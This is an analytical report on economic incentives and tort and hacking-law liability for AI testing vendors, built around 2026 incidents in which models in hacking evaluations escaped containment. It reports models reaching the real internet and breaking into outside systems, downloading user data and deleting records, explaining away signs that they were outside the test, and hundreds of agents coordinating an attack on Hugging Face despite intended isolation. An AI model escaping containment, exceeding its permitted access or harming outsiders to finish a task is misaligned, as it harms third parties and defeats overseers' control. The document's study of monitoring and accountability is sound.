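Akerlof expected sellers and buyers to develop remedies for hidden quality, such as guarantees, brand names and licences. To show that it is careful, a vendor needs a signal that a careless rival would find too expensive to copy. A promise to follow good practice is a poor signal because any vendor can publish one.

Klein and Leffler suggest that conspicuous spending can be a signal if the money is lost when the firm closes. A company that runs an expensive advertising campaign needs years of sales to earn the money back, so it has a reason to keep its customers satisfied. A vendor could make a similar commitment by building elaborate test environments that no other business could use. This would show that the vendor wants to keep its clients, but would be weaker evidence of how well it protects outsiders.

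A guarantee is more direct. Suppose a vendor in the example promises to pay its client $700,000 after any containment failure. The promise would cost a careful vendor $7,000 on average and a careless one $70,000. Including the cost of the test, the careful vendor would spend $267,000 and the careless one $270,000, so a vendor that offered the guarantee would no longer save money by being careless.

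A guarantee works only if the vendor can pay and somebody discovers the failure. If clients discovered only half of all failures, the guarantee would have to be about twice as large to have the same effect. The guarantee would also give the vendor a reason to keep quiet about any failure its client missed.

A vendor could also let clients monitor its network traffic, or let them try at any time to reach the internet from its test machines. This would be little burden to a careful vendor and could expose a careless one, although the vendor would have to keep clients from seeing each other's confidential tests. Allowing this would win business only from developers willing to pay for better containment.

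## Whether weak incentives or misjudged risk explains the failures

Containment at one vendor failed repeatedly in 2026. Weak incentives could explain the break-ins, because a vendor that bears little of the harm would be expected to spend too little on containment. The vendor could also have cared about outsiders but underestimated the danger. The table lists what to expect under each of four explanations.

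| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Weak incentives | The tester skipped precautions that cost it more than they saved it, and protected itself and its clients better than outsiders. |
| Misjudged risk | The tester skipped even cheap precautions because it thought them unnecessary. Testers with no profit motive made similar mistakes. |
| Poor communication | The vendor and developer believed different things about the test. Organisations that ran their own tests had fewer failures. |
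| Deliberate realism | The tester left the connection open on purpose because the test needed it. |

### Cheap checks and costly ones

An engineer can try to open a public website from a test machine in a few minutes. Suppose this check costs $100 in staff time. In the worked example, the vendor's own losses from a containment failure are $2 million, so the check is worth making if it lowers the chance of a failure by more than 1 in 20,000. Even a vendor with no concern for outsiders should make it. Weak incentives are therefore a poor explanation for an open connection that went unnoticed for months. More likely, people at both companies assumed the connection was closed.

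Known defences were also still adequate for these models. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during testing is a matter of "basic control measures". Irregular itself believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind, though this may not hold as models improve.

Weak incentives are a better explanation for the lack of monitoring, because monitoring costs more. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests finished. The runs in its four incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor might have had hours to react.

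Irregular says in its defence that existing monitoring tools flag almost everything in a hacking test. But Anthropic built and deployed a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test or use unexpected internet access within about six weeks of finding its first incidents. In later trials, Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A large developer could evidently build such a tool quickly once it made one a priority.

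Irregular is much smaller, with about 35 employees, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026). But it had announced an $80 million funding round in September 2025, so a shortage of money is unlikely to explain the gap.

A shortage of time may have contributed to the error. At a London conference on 3 November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular fixed this the same day. Lahav also cited time pressures, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. In its August postmortem, Irregular had mentioned its 48-to-72-hour turnaround but had not blamed it for the error.

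Time pressure would support the view that weak incentives explain the failures if clients rewarded speed and could not see how good a vendor's containment was. But the summary does not say who set the deadlines or which checks they affected.

### What the testers misjudged

Irregular's business is measuring how well models can hack, so it probably knew they could break into a poorly protected website. It describes the abilities involved as common among frontier models. But it may have misjudged how often a model would attack something outside the test.

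Irregular reports incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, which makes that mistake easier to understand. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, someone who read 300 randomly chosen transcripts would have a 3 per cent chance of seeing an incident. They would need to read about 30,000 to have a 95 per cent chance. A tester could conclude in good faith from hundreds of uneventful runs that models stay within bounds. But the connection was open whether or not a model used it, so a tester could have found the fault without finding one of the rare runs.

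Anthropic acknowledged a similar error in July, writing that a test with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk" because nothing inside it is real. The company initially thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend.

In September, Anthropic revised this diagnosis, concluding that its models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. In a simulated hacking test whose only solution was out of bounds, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic's checks before release had not detected misbehaviour this severe, so it had reason to underestimate what an open connection could lead to. It still believes that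 isolating the tests would have prevented all four incidents.

AISI offers the most direct evidence of misjudged risk. It had accepted the risks of internet access with earlier models and says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It also lacked monitoring designed for the evaluation, although it had no profit motive.

Weak incentives could still explain AISI's failure, because an externality can exist without a profit motive. AISI got more realistic results from the open connection, while outsiders bore much of the risk. But a public body whose purpose is to reduce the dangers of AI should care more about outsiders than a company would, so its failure is some evidence that good intentions were not enough.

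OpenAI's internal test also failed to contain its models, even though OpenAI's own systems were at risk. The models escaped through a previously unknown software vulnerability, which is harder to guard against than an open connection. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as AI agents improve.

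In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, the blogger Zvi writes that OpenAI ran the test without meaningful supervision after repeated warnings. OpenAI did have a warning in May, but the leaders who handled a later incident did not learn of its significance, which suggests poor internal communication as much as a decision to accept the risk.

### Misunderstandings and realism

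The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular could explain why Anthropic wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access, but a single configuration error more simply explains a fault that affected four developers. A test can also go wrong without a misunderstanding between vendor and client, as the failures at OpenAI and AISI show.

The need for realistic tests explains AISI's open connection much better than Irregular's. AISI allowed the connection so that models could download tools. Irregular says it made internet access available unintentionally, and OpenAI says its tests were "intended to be isolated from the internet". Irregular's postmortem does defend internet access as sometimes necessary, a point that CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* emphasises.

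However, a source told Sabin that these evaluations typically had internet access. If that is right, a general preference for realism may have meant that Irregular's machines could reach the internet unless someone remembered to block them.

### How the two errors can combine

A company that would lose little from a failure also has little reason to investigate how likely one is. Weak incentives can therefore lead it to misjudge the risk, and each problem makes the other more damaging.

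Suppose the vendor in the worked example thinks its yearly risk without precautions is 5 per cent, when it is really 20 per cent. The table shows how much the vendor would spend on precautions and the actual chance of a failure.

| | Counts only its own losses | Counts everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinks the risk is 5%** | $0; 20% chance of failure | $200,000; 6.7% |
| **Knows the risk is 20%** | $100,000; 10% | $500,000; 3.3% |

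In this example, correcting the vendor's estimate of the risk would halve the chance of a failure, and making the vendor count outsiders' losses would cut it by two thirds. Neither change alone would bring spending halfway to the best level of $500,000.

### Were clients better protected than outsiders?

The externality model predicts that testers will protect themselves and their clients better than they protect strangers. Anthropic's conduct before it discovered the break-ins fits this prediction well. Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in early April because it had decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It reduced access to customer data and to model weights (the files that contain a trained model), and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

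Anthropic had recognised that more capable models called for stronger security, but it writes that its effort to strengthen security missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Those tests ran on a vendor's network, where a failure would mostly harm others. Misjudging the models' abilities does not explain why Anthropic did not apply the lesson there too. A simpler oversight might, because a security team naturally begins with the systems it runs.

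AISI shows a similar pattern. It isolated the models from the rest of its own infrastructure while allowing them onto the open internet.

Irregular reports no evidence that anyone breached a customer's systems or leaked customer data, but outsiders fared worse. Anthropic now says that Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from one company and deleted records, and Meta has confirmed that its model changed a website's database, according to EconoTimes.

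The outcomes match the prediction, but they don't show how much Irregular invested in protecting each group. The models' task was to find a flag on a mock company's network, and attacking Irregular's clients would have done little to help with that. Irregular has not published a list of controls that would allow a direct comparison.

The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) offers limited evidence about what prompts spending. Attackers stole one of its API keys in March and probed its infrastructure in May. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both threats to itself as near-misses and increased its security investment. By 31 August it had also completed an initial scan of its evaluations for models hacking outsiders and found no evidence that any had.

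### Criticism and defence of Irregular's postmortem

Irregular's August postmortem should have helped to settle the cause, but it didn't give the total number of incidents, any dates, the names of people responsible for the fixes or the criteria for checking them. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained of "a lot of marketing spin" and said, "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader."

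Zack Korman, chief executive of the AI security company Embroidery, called the post "full of excuses". Justin Elze, chief technology officer at the consultancy TrustedSec, thought Irregular should have solved the monitoring problem before selling its tests.

Woodward also noticed that Irregular had described the clash of company names in three ways. It blamed human oversight, said the real domain was not widely known, and warned that new domains appear all the time. The first two are compatible, since a careless check could miss an obscure domain. The third matters more for deciding what went wrong, because the right remedy depends on when the domain appeared. If it appeared after the engineers' check, they may have been careful and unlucky, and checking again before each run would have helped. If it already existed, they needed a better check. Irregular does not say when the domain was registered.

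Woodward also said Irregular contradicted itself by describing both a single incident and a problem related to many incidents at multiple organisations. This objection is weaker, because the second description may refer to failures elsewhere, such as AISI's. His argument that a shared cause does not make several break-ins one incident is stronger, especially as Anthropic's first three cases involved different test scenarios.

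Irregular's defence is partly convincing. Monitoring a hacking test is difficult, and Irregular's plan to do more manual review is consistent with its view that such review is insufficient but necessary. The Record reported that Irregular had not said whether anyone notified the affected outsiders, but the post says Irregular ensured that they were notified. It doesn't explain who told them or when.

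The post's claim that Irregular waited for public comments from "all relevant customers" is harder to defend, because Google did not confirm its three cases until September.

According to Globes, security specialists quoted by CNBC thought the coverage was too dramatic, since developers had told the models to look for weaknesses. But they also said monitoring could have revealed the internet connection in time to stop the tests.

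### What the failures cost Irregular

No client is publicly known to have left Irregular. OpenAI and Anthropic said in August that they were still working with it. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and later resumed them under stricter conditions.

The publicity may even have helped Irregular. Gilad (2026), in the Hebrew commentary *ה-Ai ברח מהמעבדה של חברה ישראלית. מי אשם?* ("The AI escaped from an Israeli company's lab. Who is to blame?"), observed that the affair had publicly revealed the best client list Irregular could ask for. Irregular still had to investigate, suspend internet access and set up a new internal team. But it kept its best-known clients after its tests harmed several outside organisations, so it has learned that it may survive such failures.

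Clients may also stay because few vendors can do this work, or because they think Irregular will now be more careful. Anthropic says it follows a "blameless postmortem culture" and is approaching the fixes as if they were its own responsibility. This approach makes it easier for people to admit mistakes, but it also reduces the commercial penalty for making them.

Irregular promised a white paper on best practices in August. In early November it had still not announced a publication date.

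### METR's independent reviews

METR's first review was of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

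The review explains much about the agents' behaviour but little about OpenAI's incentives. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's investigation process or the company's planned fixes. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 in free API credits, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR said that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also acknowledged that its wish to maintain good relations with developers, and not to discourage them from inviting outside investigators, had affected some drafting decisions.

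METR could learn more about the Irregular cases through its agreement with Anthropic. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, covers all four incidents and lets Anthropic employees share confidential information. In October, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). Investigators with this access might find out whether anyone at Anthropic had considered checking Irregular's network. They would still need Irregular's help to learn why its staff left the connection open. AISI also plans a review with METR.

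### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Misjudged risk best explains the missing network check, because the check was worth making even for a selfish vendor. Weak incentives probably contributed to the lack of monitoring and to Anthropic's neglect of vendors during its security effort. The public evidence can't show how much each contributed.

The four developers' cases are also not independent, because they all involve the same missing live monitor. Suppose a vendor with weak incentives has a 90 per cent chance of lacking a live monitor, and a vendor that misjudged the risk has a 60 per cent chance. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should put 60 per cent on weak incentives after learning that the vendor had no monitor. Counting the missing monitor once for each developer would wrongly raise this to 84 per cent.

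Vendors' security budgets from before and after July 2026 would help distinguish weak incentives from misjudged risk, but even they could be misleading. If the vendor in the worked example learned that its risk was 80 per cent instead of 20, it would raise its containment budget from $100,000 to $300,000. It would make the same increase if its risk estimate stayed at 20 per cent but its own loss from a failure rose from $2 million to $8 million. The 2026 break-ins may have raised both the estimated risk and the vendor's loss, by alerting vendors to the danger and making clients less tolerant of it.

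To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would also need vendors' written risk estimates from before the break-ins. A low estimate would point to misjudgment, although researchers would have to ask how hard the vendor had tried to get it right. An accurate estimate, followed by a decision to put saving money or meeting a deadline first, would point to weak incentives. Messages between vendors and developers could show whether anyone had asked for internet access or questioned it.

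The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. The researchers would mainly ask what motives drove the models' misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. They could also ask the testers which precautions they had considered, what each would have cost and why they decided against it.

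## Liability for harm to outsiders

An outsider whose systems are harmed in a test can sue the vendor under tort law, which lets people seek compensation from those who harmed them even without a contract. A vendor that expects such lawsuits when it sets its containment budget has to count outsiders' losses among its own costs.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, a vendor pays for the harm its tests cause even if it was careful, whereas under the negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the court considers reasonable. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives, according to Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005).

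In the worked vendor example, a containment failure costs the vendor $2 million and outsiders $16 million. Under strict liability the vendor faces the whole $18 million, so it spends $500,000 on containment, which is also the best amount for society.

A court applying the negligence rule has to decide how much care was reasonable. The best-known test comes from a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose and sank. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. Economists apply this Hand formula to one precaution at a time, so P becomes how much that precaution lowers the chance of an accident.

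A vendor that spends $100,000 on containment fails the test, because another $400,000 would cut the chance of a failure from 10 per cent to 3.3 per cent and prevent $1.2 million of expected loss. A vendor that spends $500,000 passes, because further spending would cost more than the harm it would prevent. The $100 check of the internet connection need only lower the chance of a failure by more than 1 in 180,000 to be worthwhile, so a vendor that skipped it would struggle to defend itself.

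If the court sets the standard at $500,000, a vendor that meets it has a total expected cost of about $567,000 a year, which is $500,000 for containment plus about $67,000 in expected losses of its own. Falling just short would raise the vendor's expected cost to about $1.1 million, because it would also owe damages, so it will meet the standard. The economist John Brown proved in 1973 that both rules lead to the best level of care when courts have the information they need.

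Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm, while under negligence it also has to work out the right level of care and how much care the vendor took. Shavell points out that a court cannot include a precaution in its standard if it cannot observe that precaution. Under negligence, a vendor might therefore isolate its network, which leaves a record in its settings, but hurry through its transcripts, because nobody can tell afterwards how closely an engineer read them. Strict liability gives the vendor a reason to isolate its network and read the transcripts carefully.

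Courts can also misjudge the care they do observe. A vendor that fears a court will underestimate its precautions may take more of them than is ideal. For example, it might refuse to run any test with internet access, even when a well-monitored connection would produce a much more useful result.

The two rules also affect how many tests the vendor runs. Even at the ideal level of care, outsiders' expected losses in the example are still $533,000 a year. Under strict liability, the vendor pays this and will try to recover it through higher fees. Under negligence, outsiders bear it, so testing looks cheaper than it is. Shavell (1980) found in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that negligence leads people to do too much of a risky activity, however carefully they do it.

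### Vendors that cannot pay or that nobody traces

Liability is a weaker incentive when the vendor is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could order. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), an injurer with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of harm the same as one that causes $30,000, because it loses everything either way.

If the vendor in the worked example can lose at most $8 million in total, strict liability leads it to spend $300,000, which leaves a 5 per cent chance of a failure. A vendor with less than $500,000 to lose would spend nothing. But partial liability still helps a lot. Raising the vendor's possible loss from $2 million to $8 million lowers the total expected cost from $1.9 million to $1.2 million, and full liability would lower it only slightly further, to $1.1 million.

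A vendor may also escape paying because nobody discovers its role. If victims trace only three in eight failures to the vendor, it expects each failure to cost it $8 million, made up of $2 million in its own losses and three eighths of $16 million in damages, so it again spends $300,000. A court could correct this by multiplying damages by 8/3, to about $42.7 million. The vendor would then expect to pay $16 million in damages per failure and would spend $500,000, provided it could pay the larger sum. Shavell considers the chance of escaping liability the main justification for damages greater than the harm. But American courts award punitive damages chiefly for outrageous conduct, so a merely careless vendor would usually avoid the multiplier.

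The negligence rule works better against both problems. A vendor with $8 million to lose can meet the $500,000 standard for a total cost of about $567,000. If it ignores the standard, its cheapest option is to spend $300,000 and risk the $8 million, for an expected cost of $700,000. Complying is cheaper because it frees the vendor from damages altogether, whereas under strict liability extra care only makes damages less likely. In this example, the rule works as long as the vendor has at least about $5.6 million to lose.

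The table shows the vendor's spending and chance of failure under each rule.

| Situation | Strict liability | Negligence, with a $500,000 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Victims always trace the vendor, and it can pay in full | $500,000; 3.3% | $500,000; 3.3% |
| The vendor can lose at most $8m | $300,000; 5% | $500,000; 3.3% |
| Victims trace three failures in eight | $300,000; 5% | $500,000; 3.3% |
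| Both problems together | $192,000; 6.9% | $192,000; 6.9% |

A negligence rule loses its advantage when the vendor has few assets and is hard to trace, because ignoring the standard of care costs the vendor about $483,000, which is less than complying would cost. Multiplying damages does not help, because the vendor cannot pay even the ordinary amount.

Setting the standard of care too high can also backfire. If a court demanded $900,000 of care from a vendor with $8 million to lose, complying would cost the vendor $940,000. It would do better to spend $300,000 and risk a lawsuit.

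In this simple model, limited assets and a limited chance of being sued reduce care in the same way. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that the two can have different effects in more realistic models, and that negligence can produce less care than strict liability. The effects can differ, for example, when accidents vary in size. A vendor that can lose at most $8 million gains nothing from a precaution that would shrink a $30 million accident to $10 million, while a vendor that could pay the full damages but might not be sued would still gain from it.

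Evidence from pollution by American factories suggests that companies take less care when they are protected from liability. Before 1998, some federal courts were readier than others to make parent companies pay for cleaning up their subsidiaries' hazardous waste. The Supreme Court then overruled the stricter courts, which gave parent companies in those courts' regions stronger protection. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compares subsidiaries whose parents gained protection with others, and finds that the change raised subsidiaries' toxic emissions by 5 to 9 per cent. Factories had invested less in pollution control, and there was no sign that they had produced more. The increase came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries, as the judgment-proof theory predicts.

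The study is better evidence for the direction of the effect in the worked example than for the size of that effect. Factories release pollution continuously and can measure it, but a containment failure is a rare accident whose probability nobody knows well.

Whether real vendors are judgment-proof depends on how much harm the accident causes. Irregular could probably pay for the harm in the worked example if it has kept much of its 2025 funding. But if outsiders stood to lose $160 million and the vendor could lose at most $80 million, it would spend about $1.16 million on containment, well below the ideal $1.7 million. A small nonprofit could be judgment-proof in a much milder accident.

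Governments could require vendors to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell objects that this would exclude some firms that could pay for the harm they are expected to cause but not for the worst accident. The vendor in the example creates at most $600,000 of expected harm a year if it spends the right amount on containment, so requiring it to hold $18 million might put a useful company out of business. Other possible remedies are compulsory insurance, making a richer company share the liability, and criminal penalties, which can deter people who have little money to lose.

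### Negligence claims under present law

Tort law already applies to AI companies without any special statute. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. In one of their hypothetical cases, which closely resembles the events of 2026, researchers assessing a model ask it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment through a weakness in containment and damages machines worldwide. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the company could be liable under existing law.

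A victim would have to show that the harm was foreseeable. Before July 2026, a vendor might have argued that nobody expected a model to mistake a real company for a simulated one. That argument is much weaker after the widely reported break-ins.

Courts also consider common safety practice in the industry. Failing to follow it is strong evidence of negligence, but following it is not a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner negligent for not providing a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats had none. The court compared the price of a radio with the value of the cargo lost without one. By the same reasoning, a vendor could not excuse a lack of live monitoring by showing that its rivals had none either. A court could also demand more than the best practices that vendors and developers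 write for themselves.

A more serious obstacle for outsiders is that courts in many American states and in England generally reject negligence claims for purely economic loss. This is financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. Much of the known harm in 2026 was stolen credentials, exposed data and the time needed to respond. If a model deleted an outsider's records, the outsider might claim for property damage, but the law is unsettled on whether data counts as property.

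This limit weakens the vendor's incentives. If three quarters of the outsiders' $16 million loss were purely economic and courts ignored that part, they would count a total loss of $6 million and set the standard of care at about $246,000 instead of $500,000. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* argues that courts should allow claims for economic harm when a model does something closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. Breaking into a company's database would be a strong candidate for such a claim.

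The outsider's own carelessness, such as the weak passwords in the Irregular cases, may reduce the award. A careless victim bears part of the loss under comparative negligence, and may get nothing under the older rule of contributory negligence. Shavell shows that such defences can give both sides a reason to take care, because fully compensated victims would otherwise bear no loss.

That argument is weaker here, because the threat from ordinary criminals already gives companies a reason to fix their passwords. A large reduction in damages would therefore have little effect on victims' behaviour, but it would considerably weaken the vendor's incentive to invest in containment. If courts halved the damages in the worked example, a strictly liable vendor would cut its containment budget from $500,000 to about $347,000.

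California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers vendors as well as developers. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party was also at fault.

### Hacking statutes

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to break into other people's computers and lets some victims sue. This could help outsiders with purely economic losses, because the CFAA counts the reasonable cost of responding to a break-in and restoring data as a loss. To sue, a victim usually needs at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

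The main difficulty is intent. Congress wrote the CFAA in the 1980s with human hackers in mind. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) note in *AI Gone Rogue* that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. But they see a plausible case under a provision that applies when someone intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk. They argue that a company might be reckless if it switched off a capable model's safeguards and left the model connected to outside networks.

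This is difficult for a victim of Irregular's tests because the provision requires the access to be intentional, even though it covers damage caused recklessly. Irregular's engineers meant the models to attack machines on its own network, and Irregular says the internet access was unintentional.

Cohen and colleagues cite two cases in which a computer program did unintended damage. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, who had released a self-replicating program that spread across university, government and military computers. In 2021 a court allowed a claim that Porsche had violated the CFAA with a remote software update that damaged a car's system. But Morris deliberately released a program that would enter other people's computers, and Porsche deliberately sent its update to customers' cars. Neither case shows that a tester intends to enter a computer that it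 believes its model cannot reach.

A tester is in a weaker position if it knowingly gives a model internet access after seeing similar models stray. It has still not chosen the outsider's computer as a target, but it would find it harder to deny knowing of the risk. Prosecutors also have a new reason to take an interest, because an executive order of June 2026 directs the US attorney general to prioritise enforcement against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally.

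Like US hacking law, the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is much better suited to deliberate attacks than to careless containment. Its basic offence requires a person to intend to gain access and to know that the access is unauthorised. Another offence covers reckless damage to a computer's operation, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised. The Act also creates no right for victims to sue, so an outsider seeking compensation would need a different claim, such as negligence.

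### The first lawsuit

On 29 September 2026, a public interest law group sued OpenAI in a California state court over the break-in at Hugging Face. The group argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and failed to rein them in (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*).

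More than a dozen state attorneys general have also asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

The case could clarify what a developer owes to outsiders, but OpenAI ran that test itself, so the court will not have to divide responsibility between the company and a vendor. A ruling may also take years. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that most tort claims settle before judgment, which slows the law's development.

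Few victims may sue. In a discussion of the forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, one commenter suggests that Hugging Face could claim the cost of cleaning up, but that technically sophisticated companies prefer to stay on good terms and share information. A smaller company that spent $20,000 replacing passwords and checking its systems would not spend $100,000 on a lawsuit to recover it. A vendor can therefore do a great deal of harm and face no claims when the losses are spread across many victims.

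### Dividing damages between developer and vendor

If an outsider sues, the developer and the vendor may both have contributed to the harm. For example, the vendor may have left a connection open, while the developer lowered the model's safeguards and gave it misleading instructions.

Suppose the vendor and the developer are both strictly liable, and a court always makes each pay half of the outsiders' $16 million loss. The vendor then expects a failure to cost it $10 million, so it spends about $347,000 on containment instead of $500,000. Shavell finds that splitting damages this way leads to too little care when the parties act independently. A negligence rule works better, because a vendor that falls short of its standard of care while the developer meets its own has to pay the full amount.

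In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) proposes joint and several liability for the company that hosts a model and the one that uses it. An outsider could then collect the whole award from either company, which would have to recover the other's share itself. If the vendor in the example could pay only $6 million, the outsiders could collect the remaining $10 million from the developer.

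The developer would then have a reason to pay for better containment. If the vendor raised its budget from $300,000 to $500,000, the developer's expected loss would fall by about $167,000 a year. The vendor would be about $67,000 worse off, after counting the reduction in its own risk. Any payment between those amounts would leave both better off, and outsiders would be safer too. But the developer would have to check that the vendor had improved its containment, which developers have found hard to do.

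Courts could also make the developer vicariously liable, meaning liable for the vendor's carelessness as well as its own. Shavell supports such liability when a large contractor can influence a small subcontractor that could not pay for an accident. A developer fits this description, since it can set conditions before it hands over a model, as Anthropic now does. However, a company is not usually liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor it hires, although American courts make exceptions for especially dangerous work. Vicarious liability would also raise litigation costs by giving victims more companies to sue.

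Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that leading AI developers are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting and deploying their models may deserve a share. In the Irregular tests, the argument for assigning Irregular a substantial share is stronger because it controlled the network through which the models escaped.

A contract can change who finally pays by including an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses, often including court-ordered damages. An indemnity does not stop an outsider from suing either company, but it affects how careful each company will be.

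If the developer indemnifies the vendor against all outsiders' claims, the vendor again risks only its own $2 million and will spend $100,000 on containment. The developer then has reason to require $500,000 of containment in the contract, but it must be able to enforce that requirement. If the vendor instead indemnifies the developer, it can pay only the $6 million it has available for damages, leaving the developer liable for the other $10 million. An indemnity protects outsiders best when it places the cost on a company that can pay the damages and control the risk. Contracts between developers and vendors are usually confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which company bears the cost.

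### Strict liability for dangerous tests

American courts apply strict liability to some "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas or keeping wild animals. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how great the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is and whether it is common.

Porcaro argues that advanced AI belongs in this category because care cannot remove its risk to other people's computers. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from deciding what reasonable care means in a field where research changes quickly. An outsider would not have to prove what the vendor had failed to do, and so would not need its settings or transcripts for that purpose.

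Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities fits hacking tests better than some other uses of AI. Courts are reluctant to impose it on a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control, but a test vendor runs the model on its own network and chooses the model's task. Hacking tests also meet the requirement that the activity be uncommon, because only a few organisations run them. Shavell (2018) rejects that requirement, arguing that strict liability can be desirable for common activities if they are dangerous enough.

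The Irregular cases weaken the argument for the proposal. If a few minutes' check would have revealed the open connection, reasonable care could have greatly reduced the risk. OpenAI's test, in which the models exploited an unknown vulnerability, is a better example of a danger that remains despite precautions, though closer supervision might have stopped the models.

Courts have also traditionally used this doctrine for physical injuries and property damage, as Porcaro acknowledges. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI companies if they see AI as socially useful. He expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

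Ramakrishnan proposes a compromise that would make negligence easier to prove. When a model does something closely analogous to a crime, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people could expect, a jury could hear the case even if the victim had no further evidence of carelessness. Lior similarly notes that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer a fault without examining the car's data. Ramakrishnan's compromise would help an outsider who knows that a model broke in but cannot find out how the vendor configured its network. The vendor could still defend itself by showing that it had taken care, so it would have reason to keep good records.

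### Protecting independent testing

Liability could also discourage tests that the public needs. Suppose the vendor earns $700,000 a year before paying for containment and accidents, and clients will not pay higher fees. It would stay open under negligence, where its expected cost is $567,000, but close under strict liability, where its expected cost is $1.1 million.

If the tests benefit only the vendor and its clients, closing is the right result, because the work's total cost to everyone exceeds its value. If the tests also make released models safer, to a degree worth $5 million a year to the public, closing would be a serious loss. In this example, strict liability produces the wrong result once the public benefit exceeds $400,000. Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly on these grounds, since it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others. Paying vendors directly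 for useful tests would also solve the problem, by letting strict liability apply without driving them out.

Fear of lawsuits can also stop companies from looking for problems. Anthropic's search of its own transcripts exposed it to claims that might otherwise never have arisen. Ramakrishnan warns that liability discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks while society relies on them to do so.

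A vendor's incentive to gather evidence of danger depends partly on the liability rule. Under negligence, a document showing that staff knew of a danger can help prove carelessness. A commenter on the no-fault liability proposal argues that strict liability would remove this reason to avoid gathering evidence. But a vendor would still have a strong reason not to discover that it had harmed someone. Cohen and colleagues, however, advise companies to document every decision to reduce safeguards, because a written risk analysis can help them defend themselves against a charge of recklessness. Records showing that a vendor ignored warnings would hurt its defense.

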